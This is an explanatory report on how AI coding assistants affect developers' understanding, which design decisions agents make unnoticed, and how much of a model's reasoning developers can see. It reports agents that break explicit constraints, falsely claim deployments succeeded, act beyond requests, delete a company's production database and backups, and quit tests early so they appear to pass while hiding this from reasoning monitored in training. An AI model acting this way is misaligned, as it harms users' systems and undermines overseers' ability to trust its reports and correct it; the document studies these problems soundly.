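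Scores differed more by how people accepted the agent's edits. Six users sometimes sent their next prompt without reviewing the last edit, which accepted it automatically, and they averaged 61.5%. Seven users sometimes accepted changes file by file, and they averaged 77.7%, still below the chatbot group's average. But the file-by-file users had also scored higher on the earlier web skills test, at 71.4% against 60.3%, so at least part of the gap probably existed before they used the agent.

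Oertel and colleagues found a similar pattern with a chat assistant. Participants took longer per fault if they had kept more of the generated code or copied more of the task description into their prompts, and longest if they had done both. Those who rated themselves more proficient with AI also took longer, so experience with the tools did not seem to protect them.

These analyses were exploratory, and nobody told participants how to prompt or review. A student who doesn't care about the task may both copy the requirements and pay little attention to the result, in which case banning copying would achieve little. To find out whether reviewing improves understanding, researchers would have to randomly assign people to review each file or accept everything.

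### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether developers learn less about an unfamiliar library when AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 developers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. The developers had 35 minutes for two tasks. Half, assigned at random, were allowed to use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the full solutions. All the developers then took a quiz without AI.

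The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower (*d* = 0.738, *p* = 0.010). According to the AI company Anthropic's account of the trial, the group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without AI, so it earned about a quarter fewer marks. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and so had no commercial reason to want this result. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

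The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to developers without AI running into more errors (a median of three, versus one with AI) and having to resolve them alone. This is plausible, but the trial did not vary the number of errors independently. Typing seems to matter less, since participants who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it.

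Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
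| Delegated all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then delegated all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the assistant to debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

Participants chose these approaches themselves, so the table does not show that asking for explanations causes people to learn more. Developers who are curious or already know more about the subject may ask better questions and would have scored higher anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of two people. Those two at first worked much like the developers who delegated everything, having the assistant write the code, but differed in what they asked afterwards.

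Firmer evidence that the way AI gives help affects learning comes from outside programming. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. A GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17% compared with students who had no AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. The trial assigned students to versions at random, so their own habits cannot explain the difference. Fan also reports a trial with 211 people in which those given an assistant later scored higher without it, and most of the gain lasted a week. AI help therefore doesn't always reduce learning, and the result for Trio may be specific to developers working quickly with a tool that would write all the code on request.

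### Understanding an existing system

Most professional programming involves changing existing systems, and the experiments on this kind of work found no clear loss of understanding. For *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add one feature to an unfamiliar 3,818-line sports application without AI, then another with GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, the students' code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, up from 4.2, and they finished the first part of the work in half the time. They answered 48% of the questions about the codebase correctly, compared with 52% without Copilot, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.59).

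Fifteen people are too few to rule out a moderate loss of understanding. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they had already spent up to half an hour in the same application before using it. That familiarity should have raised their scores with Copilot, which could have hidden a loss, although tiredness could have lowered them.

The students who understood the codebase better reread code they had just written 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. The students who understood less spent 24.0% of their time reading Copilot's responses, compared with 8.2% for those who understood more. Like the developers learning Trio, these students chose how to work, so it is unclear whether rereading the code improved their understanding or whether better programmers reread more.

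Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, used a larger system, an online shop with nearly 250 files. Twenty-one students added user registration, some using ChatGPT with GPT-4o and others using only the web. They then sketched the system's architecture, answered questions about the code, and built a similar login feature without outside help. According to Oertel and colleagues, the students with and without AI showed no major difference in comprehension.

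Alakmeh and colleagues argue that developers differ widely in ways the averages don't show. They describe "self-sufficient" developers, who understood and made the changes themselves; "understanding-gated" developers, who made their own plan but relied on AI to carry it out; and "AI-steered" developers, who did well with AI and struggled without it. The distinction is useful, but the researchers used the same recordings, results and questionnaires both to define these types and to compare them, so it is not surprising that they found the AI-steered developers understood little.

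Both experiments involved students, but *Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) observed ten experienced developers using a Copilot agent on an unfamiliar application. For eight of them, test results and understanding were either both good or both poor. Of the other two, one passed most of the tests but could not explain the solution, and one passed few but explained it well. The developers who most often asked the agent to check its work tended to do the least testing of their own. Nobody worked without AI, so the study cannot show whether the agent reduced anyone's understanding.

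### Cognitive debt

Cognitive debt is the gap between how well people understand a system and how well they need to understand it to work on it. The name comes from technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. *Comprehension debt* and *epistemic debt* are closely related terms. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) links epistemic debt to a developer's ability to explain or repair an AI-assisted program.

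Cognitive debt is defined relative to the work, so a developer can have it for one task and not for another. A developer who knows what inputs a generated payment module needs may understand enough to call it from another program. That knowledge is not enough to fix the module if it starts charging customers twice. Cognitive debt existed before AI, because developers forget their own code and inherit other people's, but with AI they can have it for code they produced the same day.

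A small loss of understanding per module can add up if AI also increases the amount of code. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer writes ten modules a month by hand and understands 80% of what they need to know about them. Their gap in understanding then grows by the equivalent of two modules a month. If an agent lets them produce 40 modules a month with 60% understanding, the gap grows by 16 modules a month. That is eight times as fast, although understanding per module has fallen by a quarter.

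A team's debt depends on how knowledge is spread among its members as well as on how much each one knows. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) points out that no single developer needs to understand a whole system. A team can manage well if someone understands each part and the others know whom to ask. But each member may understand their own part while nobody knows how the parts fit together.

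Storey describes a student team on an entrepreneurship course that got stuck in week eight, when simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, none could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how parts of the system were meant to work together. They had not written down their reasons either, a separate problem that Storey calls intent debt. The example illustrates the idea well, but it is a single case, and a hurried student team could get into the same trouble without AI.

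AI could increase a team's debt by replacing conversations between colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study about junior developers, found that in 12 of 13 accounts AI had taken over questions about implementation, syntax and choice of library. Senior colleagues still got questions about project conventions, business rules and architecture. If that is typical, teams are keeping the conversations that matter most for their shared understanding. However, most participants thought that learning through AI was shallower.

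Storey argues that cognitive debt tends to stay hidden, partly because people who accept AI output with little scrutiny become more confident even when it is wrong. The experiments suggest that developers notice at least some of the loss. Balepur's agent users rated their understanding lower than the chatbot users did. Of the 33 participants who rated their understanding for Oertel, 12 rated it higher for their hand-written program, 18 rated it equally for both programs and three rated it higher for the generated one. Higher ratings also went with faster fault-finding. But noticing the loss did not put people off agents, and even Balepur's chatbot users said they would rather have one for their next task, rating that option 3.9 out of 5 against 2.7 for the chatbot.

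A team's debt is harder to measure. Storey's warning signs include changes with unexpected results, newcomers who take a long time to become useful, and a system that only one or two people understand. All of these can have other causes, such as poor documentation or staff turnover. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a review of 76 practitioner sources, found reports of harm to maintainability, expertise and shared knowledge, and calls for validated measures of individual and team understanding. The experiments described here all tested individuals, so the case that AI increases a team's debt still depends mainly on practitioners' reports and extrapolation from individuals.

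### Older models and short tasks

These experiments are better evidence of the direction of the effect in late 2026 than of its size. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, which are far weaker than the models developers now use, and most participants had a chat assistant or autocomplete, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require less participation than a chat window. Better models also leave people fewer errors to fix and learn from. Five of Oertel's participants said mistakes they had made while programming helped them find the planted faults later.

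Better models might also help because, as Oertel and colleagues suggest, their code may be closer to what developers expect. Eight participants in that study blamed their weaker understanding on generated code that differed from what they would have written, for example because it used unfamiliar functions or was too complex. Balepur's agent users also understood their programs better when the code was shorter and had fewer comments. However, clearer code helps only developers who read it, and they have less reason to read code from a more reliable agent. For developers who delegate as freely as many of these participants did, newer agents seem more likely to widen the gap in understanding than to close it, though none of these experiments tested that.

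The tasks were also too short to show whether the difference in understanding would grow or shrink over time. Participants worked for a few hours at most and answered questions soon afterwards, when those who had written code by hand still remembered it. After six months they would have forgotten much of it, so the difference could shrink. But on a real project, changes that nobody had studied would also have accumulated by then, and each could make the next one harder to understand.

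Participants also had little reason to study their code. Balepur and Oertel did not warn them about the later tests, and nobody would have to maintain the programs. Shen and Tamkin's developers knew that a quiz was coming, but the instructions encouraged them to work as fast as possible. These conditions are more like building a rushed prototype than maintaining a service that developers are on call for. Professionals who have worked on a system for years also have knowledge of it that these participants lacked, which probably makes an agent's changes easier to understand. They may therefore lose less understanding per change than the students did, unless they make so many changes that they stop reading them.

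## Which decisions does an assistant make unnoticed?

A developer can understand every line an assistant writes and still miss a decision, because the code shows what the assistant chose but not the alternatives. Short requests leave many choices open, and assistants usually settle them without asking. Agents also sometimes take actions that the developer had ruled out or never requested.

### "Add password reset"

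Suppose a developer asks an assistant to "add password reset" to a website. A user who has forgotten their password should be able to enter an email address, receive a link and choose a new password. The link contains a token, a long random code that shows the person received the email. The request leaves at least six questions open.

| Question | A choice the assistant might make | Where a reviewer could see it | What is hard to reverse |
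|---|---|---|---|
| How long does the link last? | 24 hours | A number in the diff, unless a library sets it | Very little |
| How does the site store the token? | As plain text | A line in the diff | Account takeovers after a database leak |
| What does the site tell someone whose address has no account? | "No account found" | A message in the diff | Disclosure of who has an account |
| Which library does the assistant add? | A new package for sending email | A line in the list of dependencies | The library, once other code relies on it |
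| How does the site log failures? | It doesn't | Only as missing code | The lack of any record of past attacks |
| What do the tests cover? | A successful reset | Only as missing tests | Harm from faults that the tests would have caught |

If each question had only two reasonable answers, 64 different designs would fit the request. The developer gets one of them.

Most of this code would be easy to change, but the harm it does in the meantime may be permanent. If the site stores tokens as plain text, an attacker who can read the database can take over any account by requesting a reset and using the token. A short time limit gives little protection because the attacker can use the token immediately. The site could instead store a hash, a scrambled version from which nobody can practically recover the token. Switching to hashes takes a few lines of code but does not undo earlier takeovers.

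For an unknown address, the message "No account found" helps a user who has made a typo, but it also lets anyone check whether a particular person has an account, which could be sensitive on a medical or dating site. Showing everyone the same message protects privacy but leaves the user with the typo waiting for an email that never comes. The right choice depends on what the site is for, which the developer probably knows better than the assistant.

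Besides logs and tests, the assistant might leave out a limit on repeated requests or a step that logs out other devices after a password reset. A reviewer will notice these omissions only if they already know to look for them.

### Alternatives the developer doesn't see

A reviewer could check the reset code carefully, find no fault in it, and still not know that the company's login service already offers password resets. Melo notes that assistants often explain what their code does without saying which alternatives they considered or why the chosen solution suits the project. The reason for rejecting an alternative matters because it may be something the developer could easily change.

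*What Fable Actually Chooses*, an analysis of the tools that Anthropic's Claude models pick, describes a case in which Claude Fable 5 wrote its own login code instead of using Supabase, a hosted service. It did so because Supabase needed an account and keys that only the user could create. A developer willing to spend a few minutes creating an account might have preferred the service. Fable 5 explained its reason in this case, but it named a product that could later replace its code for only 53 of the 163 features it built itself. Some of the other 110 may have had no alternative worth naming.

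An agent can also consider an alternative without leaving any sign of it in the diff. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to add a function for looking up tasks to a small web application. In one set of 45 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the existing task code wrote IDs as numbers, while some or all of the similar project code wrote them as text. The agent had the project files in its context every time and discussed the conflict in 22 transcripts, but it always followed the task code. Someone reviewing only the new function would have seen a numeric ID and had no reason to suspect an inconsistency.

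### Default choices

Models have strong default choices when nothing in the project guides them. Zhu and colleagues gave four agents six choices between designs that worked equally well, such as whether to write an identifier as a number or as text. With no relevant examples, the agents made the same choice as one another in 359 of 360 runs. When all the relevant existing code did the opposite, they followed the code, also in 359 of 360 runs.

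Following existing code is usually what a developer wants. It becomes a problem if the old design was a mistake or no longer fits, since code rarely records why someone chose it. The agents' choices could also depend on details few developers would think about. In one setting, an agent copied two examples in 0 of 15 runs, but in all 15 when the examples were moved to different files. A written rule almost always determined the agents' choice, but developers can write rules only for decisions they know exist.

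Defaults also change between models. *What Fable Actually Chooses* collected 810 responses to open requests such as "add caching", which means storing results so that a program need not fetch or compute them again. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did so in 57% of its caching choices. For authentication, or checking who a user is, the share of custom code rose from 52% to 64%. A developer who upgrades the model may get a different design from the same request. The tests used only four starter projects, so the percentages may not hold for established systems. The publisher also sells similar benchmarks to software vendors.

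*Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists several decisions involved in choosing a library: whether to use one at all, which package and version to take, and whether something already in the project would do. A new package brings its own dependencies, any of which may contain a vulnerability or need updates for years. Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, describe how an agent asked to add authentication may install a password library without mentioning it in its reply. The developer may not find out until a security audit or licence check. Their paper is a plan for an experiment, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

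Some models also seem to choose popular libraries by default. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), the first systematic study of the subject, covered eight models. According to Lulla and colleagues, these models used popular libraries such as NumPy unnecessarily in about 45% of cases.

The version number is even easier to overlook. In tests for *YUL* (2026), a security tool for coding agents, two agents set up automated workflows on GitHub. They specified version 4 of a standard component from memory in every run, although version 7 was out. The same agents rarely chose old versions in languages where they added libraries with a command that looks up the latest release. The number appears in the diff, but a reviewer who doesn't know the current version has no reason to question it.

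### How often agents ask

Agents could avoid many of these guesses by asking, but they seldom do. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 419 programming problems with missing requirements and allowed up to five questions on each. With an ordinary prompt, the models asked between 14% and 32% of the questions the benchmark counted as necessary. GPT-5.5 asked 15%. At that rate, a developer who requested a password-reset feature would be asked roughly one of the six open questions, though the benchmark's problems are simpler than a real feature and the models ran at low reasoning effort.

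It can be hard to tell from finished work that the agent guessed. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 20 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and context. The 48 tasks included setting directory permissions and writing reports from access logs. The agents completed 77.0% of runs when they had full instructions and 77.5% when the instructions left out the rules on what they were allowed to do. But the share of runs that complied with those rules fell from 98.7% to 4.7%.

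Nobody had told the agents the rules, so it would be unfair to call this disobedience. But the result does show that completing a task is poor evidence that an agent understood its limits. The harness also affected how often agents asked. When information was missing or ambiguous, they asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. A developer's choice of product may therefore affect which decisions they are asked to make.

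Agents can do much better when someone tells them to ask. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from paid software jobs on the freelance site Upwork and told agents to clarify the requirements with a simulated client before writing code. GPT-6 Astra then scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, so low rates of asking don't necessarily mean that models can't find the gaps. But Astra's software passed all the tests on only 67 of the 100 tasks.

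Asking more questions would not help much if they were about things the user had already said. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate computer applications, not coding assistants. On information-finding tasks, where users left most unsaid, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Across all models and tasks, 24% of the questions were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

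Reading an agent's plan may not reveal all of these decisions either. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents worked out before coding with a verified list of what they should have covered. Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make a change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and 41.6% of those about constraints and testing. By that measure, a plan for a password reset feature would be more likely to name the right file than to mention a test for expired links.

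### Security moves from writing to review

Security requirements are especially easy to leave out, because a feature can work without them. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers, with one to five years' experience, about security and AI. They then watched 14 of them use Gemini 2.5 Pro through a command-line agent. Each engineer chose whether to build a function for updating user profiles, start a new project or debug a file upload. The instructions deliberately did not mention security.

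None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it. (One passage in the paper gives the number as 12 of 14.) Only two caught security problems that the task had not pointed out. One noticed that the profile code trusted the user ID in the incoming request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. After the AI had fixed the original fault, the other asked it whether any security concerns remained and learned of a risk they had not considered. Neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI seemed to explain who caught a problem.

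Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI shifts engineers from preventing security problems while writing code to reacting to them in review. This fits what they observed, but nobody did the tasks without AI, so the study can't show that the same engineers would have been more careful writing the code themselves. One engineer said they would not have accepted the same result at work. A newer model might also have added more protections by default. Still, if the request doesn't mention security and the model doesn't add it, someone has to catch the problem in review, and 12 of these 14 engineers did not.

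Some engineers described losing oversight in their own work. One said, "I become lazy with AI tools", and admitted overlooking things and not reading line by line, but thought the extra productivity was worth it. Another said people were blindly accepting code and blamed executives for pushing AI without understanding its risks. A third had taken away an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unintended changes.

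The same worry appears in public discussion. Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues (2026), in *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants*, collected 14,253 comments about GitHub Copilot from Stack Overflow, Reddit and Hacker News. They used keywords and manual checks to select 383 about security, privacy or trust, dating from June 2021 to March 2025, and grouped them by subject. Declining trust and overdependence on AI was one of the four main areas of concern. People who post about security are probably more worried than most developers, so these comments don't show how common the concerns are.

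### When agents go beyond their instructions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of agents departing from what developers want, analysed logs of 20,574 real work sessions from 1,639 repositories. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. Two experts checked a sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% genuine. The full set contained 16,118 episodes, some in more than one category.

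| What the agent did | Example | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration | 38.3% |
| Misread the developer's intent | Built endless scrolling instead of separate pages | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | Claimed a deployment had succeeded when it had not | 22.6% |
| Wrote faulty code | Broke a feature that had worked | 17.8% |
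| Misdiagnosed the project | Blamed the cache for a fault in one file | 11.6% |
| Went beyond the request | Changed code when asked only for an explanation | 10.2% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | Used the wrong file path | 2.9% |

Unstated decisions contribute to these problems. In 44.1% of the episodes where an agent misread the developer's intent, the request left out something important. But clearer requests would not prevent the most common problem, because in those cases the developer had already stated the constraint.

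About 90% of episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these 11, an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. In another, an agent published a release without confirmation. These figures are uncertain because GPT-5.4's severity ratings matched the experts' only 64% of the time.

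These figures leave out decisions that developers never noticed. If an assistant stores reset tokens as plain text and nobody objects, the log contains no episode. The method also makes developers look essential to fixing problems. In the few episodes with a visible resolution, 91.5% of the fixes followed an objection from the developer, but Tang and colleagues had found the episodes by searching for objections. The rate of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, although broken constraints and false reports made up a growing share of them. The decline may mean that agents improved or that developers checked less.

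### The PocketOS deletion

Controlled tests can catch overreach that a developer might miss. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it stated the action and its target and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary. Signs that a mistake would have wide effects barely reduced the agents' willingness to act.

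Most of these instructions were deliberately vague, so the rates don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work. Ji and colleagues also turned off requests for confirmation, so the experiment measures what agents do without outside intervention.

A 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses rely on, shows how serious that can be. According to Ji and colleagues' summary, an agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. It acted on the live system instead and deleted the company's production database and the backups of its storage volume, which disrupted the rental businesses.

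The agent chose to act outside the staging environment and to delete data, neither of which its user had asked for. It could do so only because its access to the live system covered both the database and the backups. No safeguard stopped the deletion in time. Ji and colleagues point out that the instruction did not enforce the limit to staging. A clearer instruction might have helped, but the agent could still have ignored or misread it, as agents did with many explicit constraints in Tang's sessions. Credentials that worked only in staging would have protected the live database whatever the agent decided, and backups it could not access would have let the company recover.

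## How much of a model's reasoning can developers see?

A reasoning trace could reveal some of these unnoticed decisions before they reach the code. If an assistant considered hashing password reset tokens and decided against it, the trace might include the reason. But developers who use the leading commercial models generally can't read the full trace. They see a summary, or nothing unless they change a setting.

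### What the main products show

Anthropic has reduced how much of its models' reasoning developers can see. In October 2025, its documentation stated that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary written by a different model. Developers who needed the full reasoning from a Claude 4 model had to contact Anthropic's sales team. According to Anthropic's late 2026 documentation, *Thinking*, no display setting returns the full reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary by default, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 return no readable reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary.

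These defaults apply to Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use the model. Several of the newer models offer three settings.

| Setting | Reasoning | Progress updates |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted (the default) | Nothing readable | Nothing readable |
| Updates (a test feature) | Nothing readable | Short text |
| Summarized | Summary | Short text, in the same format as the reasoning |

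A progress update is a note that the model writes between tool calls for the person watching. In Anthropic's example, an agent fixing a login test that fails after an hour writes that the retry code never refreshes an expired token and that it is about to edit the file. Developers can follow the work from such notes, but the notes are closer to a work report than to a reasoning trace. The models also write fewer of them during long chains of tool calls. Developers can ask the model to include its reasoning in the answer, but Anthropic warns that several newer models may refuse.

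Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, said in April 2026 that it hid reasoning by default and that developers could turn summaries back on. It also limits some views of its actions. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, developers following a session remotely can watch the tool calls of a foreground subagent, a helper that the main agent starts. They see only a status for subagents that run in the background, which is the default.

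OpenAI has a similar policy. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) that ChatGPT users see only summaries, while OpenAI's API returns the reasoning trace in encrypted form. The API also reports how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model used for reasoning. In 2025, Google replaced the detailed reasoning in AI Studio, its web tool for developers, with a summary.

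Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model such as Qwen3-32B. Developers who run one on their own machine can read the full trace, because the machine generates it. A coding tool built on an open-weight model may still hide the trace, and developers who use the model through a hosting company see only what the company passes on.

### Carrying a trace without being able to read it

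A coding agent usually runs partly on the developer's machine and partly on the provider's servers. Suppose the agent is fixing the login fault. The model reasons about the problem, generates an instruction to run a test and stops. A program on the developer's machine runs the test and sends the result to the server. The server may not keep the conversation between requests, so the program sends all of it again each time. The model also needs its earlier reasoning, or it would have to work out again why the test was needed.

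The provider therefore encrypts the whole trace with a key that only it holds, and sends the encrypted text along with the request to run the test. The program on the developer's machine stores this text, which the developer cannot read, and returns it unchanged with the test result. The server decrypts it and gives the reasoning back to the model, which then continues.

Green found that the encrypted text gets longer when the model reasons more, and that altering any of it produces an error. Developers can therefore estimate how much the model reasoned, but they cannot see what it considered or correct the reasoning by editing it. If they add their own text to a block of omitted reasoning before sending it back, Anthropic's server ignores the addition.

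This arrangement also limits what a company can audit. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (McCanna, June 2026) describes opening the session logs that Claude Code saves locally and finding a 600-character encrypted string where McCanna expected the text of the reasoning. A company can still record the agent's inputs, outputs and actions, which are enough to establish that it deleted a file, for example, but may not show why.

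Anthropic has since restricted how developers can use these encrypted blocks. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some people had got Claude to reveal its reasoning by changing earlier parts of a conversation. On Anthropic's newest models, the API now checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged, although on some of them the check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Several models also accept a block only from the account that created it or a linked one, partly because the reasoning may contain private information that someone sharing a log can't see and so can't remove.

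### Why providers hide reasoning

Anthropic says it encrypts the trace mainly to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the output of an existing one. It considers reasoning especially useful for this, and argues that the new model could gain the original's abilities without its safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors from copying its models.

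Preventing distillation is a weaker reason for leaving out the summary, because a summary reveals much less than the full reasoning. Anthropic's reason is speed. Claude Code doesn't have to wait for a summary if nobody will see it, and on the API the answer starts to appear sooner. Leaving out the summary doesn't save money, since developers pay for all the reasoning tokens either way.

Another reason to hide reasoning is to avoid clutter. Cherny said Claude Code hides it because "most people don't look at it", although 67.0% of practitioners in one survey said they check traces or logs. An agent that runs for hours can produce far more text than anyone would read. Speed and clutter are good reasons for a short default view, but not for withholding the full trace from developers who are willing to wait and read it.

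Providers may also want traces to remain useful for detecting misbehaviour. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that sometimes quit tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor with access only to the model's actions detected 60% of these cases, while one that also had access to the model's reasoning detected 95%. When researchers penalised a model during training for what its reasoning contained, it cheated less but did not stop, and its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating.

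A company that shows reasoning traces to customers has a reason to train the model to make them more presentable, and that training could make the traces less useful as evidence. This is a reason not to train traces that way, but it supports hiding them only if the company would otherwise do so. Hiding them also means that only the provider can read them. A provider may look for cheating, but it is unlikely to notice, for example, that an agent has misunderstood which customers a discount applies to.

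### Why developers want to see it

In 2025, users of Google AI Studio objected to losing the detailed reasoning trace. In the forum thread *Massive Regression*, one user wrote that they could see within a paragraph of the trace that the model had misunderstood the request, then rewrite it and try again. The trace also helped them decide whether thousands of tokens of earlier reasoning were still useful or should be removed from the conversation. The user also complained that customers could no longer check the token count on their bill against the text.

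Claude Code users gave similar reasons in the discussion under Cherny's April comment. One often noticed from the reasoning that they had left an instruction out of their request. Another mostly read it after something had gone wrong, to work out what to change before trying again. A third had written a program that sent the agent a correction when its reasoning contained words such as "pragmatic", which in that user's experience meant a poor fix was coming.

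Some other users were less convinced. One had often seen Claude write confused reasoning and then do the right thing, so interrupting it would have been a mistake. Another argued that the code is always better evidence of what the model is doing. That is true of finished code, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to stop the agent before it writes the wrong thing. A reasoning trace also may not reflect what produced the answer.

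These comments come from people who cared enough to join the discussion, so they are weak evidence of how many developers would benefit. Whether an early look is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent misreads one request in 20, a quick look reveals half of the misreadings, and catching one saves 20 minutes. Each look would then save 30 seconds on average (5% × 50% × 20 minutes). That is enough time to glance at a list of files, but rarely enough to read a long trace.

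### Claude Code hides file names, then reasoning

In February 2026, Claude Code stopped listing the files it read and instead showed a count, such as "Read 3 files". File names are part of the action log, not the reasoning, but developers used them for the same purpose. One chief technology officer wrote that files with "payment" in their names could belong to different parts of a business, and wanted to see in the first three seconds that Claude had opened the right ones before moving on to another task.

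In the same discussion, Cherny said that early versions of Claude Code could run for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, while the latest model could run for minutes, hours or days. The output had become overwhelming in a terminal, the text window in which many developers use the tool. Anthropic had tested the shorter display internally for more than a month, and Cherny said most users preferred it.

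Cherny accepted that the change had not worked for some users. Anthropic partly reversed it by altering "verbose mode", an existing option for more detailed output, to show file names again without the reasoning. The default remained a count. Several users, including a blind developer who relied on a screen reader, still wanted a separate setting. The developer pointed out that sighted users can skip extra output, but a screen reader reads out every line. The count gave too little information and the detailed view gave too much. Cherny replied that the new verbose mode should solve this.

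Claude Code next began to hide the reasoning itself. In the logs of one developer, Ben Vanik, it showed all of its reasoning text until 4 March, then hid 1.5% of the reasoning blocks on 5 March, 58.4% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. The gradual increase suggests that Anthropic introduced the change in stages.

### Laurenzo's complaint

In early April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. Laurenzo wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", as quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*. The issue contained an analysis of 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Vanik (2026) published the same analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, with a note that Claude had written it from Vanik's logs.

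The main finding was that Claude read an average of 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that Claude had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. An agent that edits without reading is more likely to duplicate existing code or break a project's conventions, and Vanik's analysis reports both problems. It attributes them to shallower reasoning and links the decline to the date when the reasoning stopped being visible.

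Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change", meaning that it changed the display but not how much the model reasoned. Cherny suggested that Claude might have misread the logs by taking missing text for missing reasoning. Cherny also named two changes that could have reduced the reasoning itself. On 9 February, Anthropic had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model set how long it reasons. On 3 March, it had lowered the default effort, a setting for how much work the model puts into a response, from high to medium.

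Lower effort was only part of the explanation. In the Hacker News discussion *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort. Claude had made up details, such as a version number and a list of packages, on turns where it did no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny thought adaptive thinking was allowing too little reasoning on some turns.

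The complaints spread beyond GitHub. *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) described users on several sites comparing tests and anecdotes to find out what had changed, and Fortune (2026) reported that users were angry about what they saw as a lack of openness.

### Anthropic's postmortem

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirmed that users were right about the decline and attributed it to three changes. The first was the lower default effort, which Anthropic dates to 4 March and reversed on 7 April. Anthropic had announced the change in the product and later made the setting more prominent, but most users kept the default. Similarly, probably only a minority of users will use an optional setting for reasoning summaries.

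The second was a bug introduced on 26 March. Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a developer returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it kept clearing reasoning on every turn after that. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices, so it repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

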